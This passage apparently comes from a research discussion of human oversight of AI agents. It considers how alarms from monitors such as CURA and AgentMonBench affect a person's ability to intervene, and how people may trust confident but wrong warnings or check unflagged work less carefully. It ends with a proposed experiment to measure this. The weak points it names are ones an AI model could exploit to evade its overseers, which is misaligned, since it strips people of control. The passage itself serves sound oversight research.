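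The form of the warning could change that figure a lot. CURA's alarm indicates that a run is in trouble but not why, so a person would have to find the problem herself while the agent kept working or waited. A monitor in AgentMonBench names a decision and cites its evidence, which she could check much faster, but she might also accept a warning that is confident, specific and wrong. Zhu and Cai caution against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control, and the same caution applies to alarms.

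People may also check unflagged work less carefully than they would without a filter. To measure this, researchers would have to plant some errors that the filter flags and others that it misses, then compare how many of each type people catch with and without the filter.
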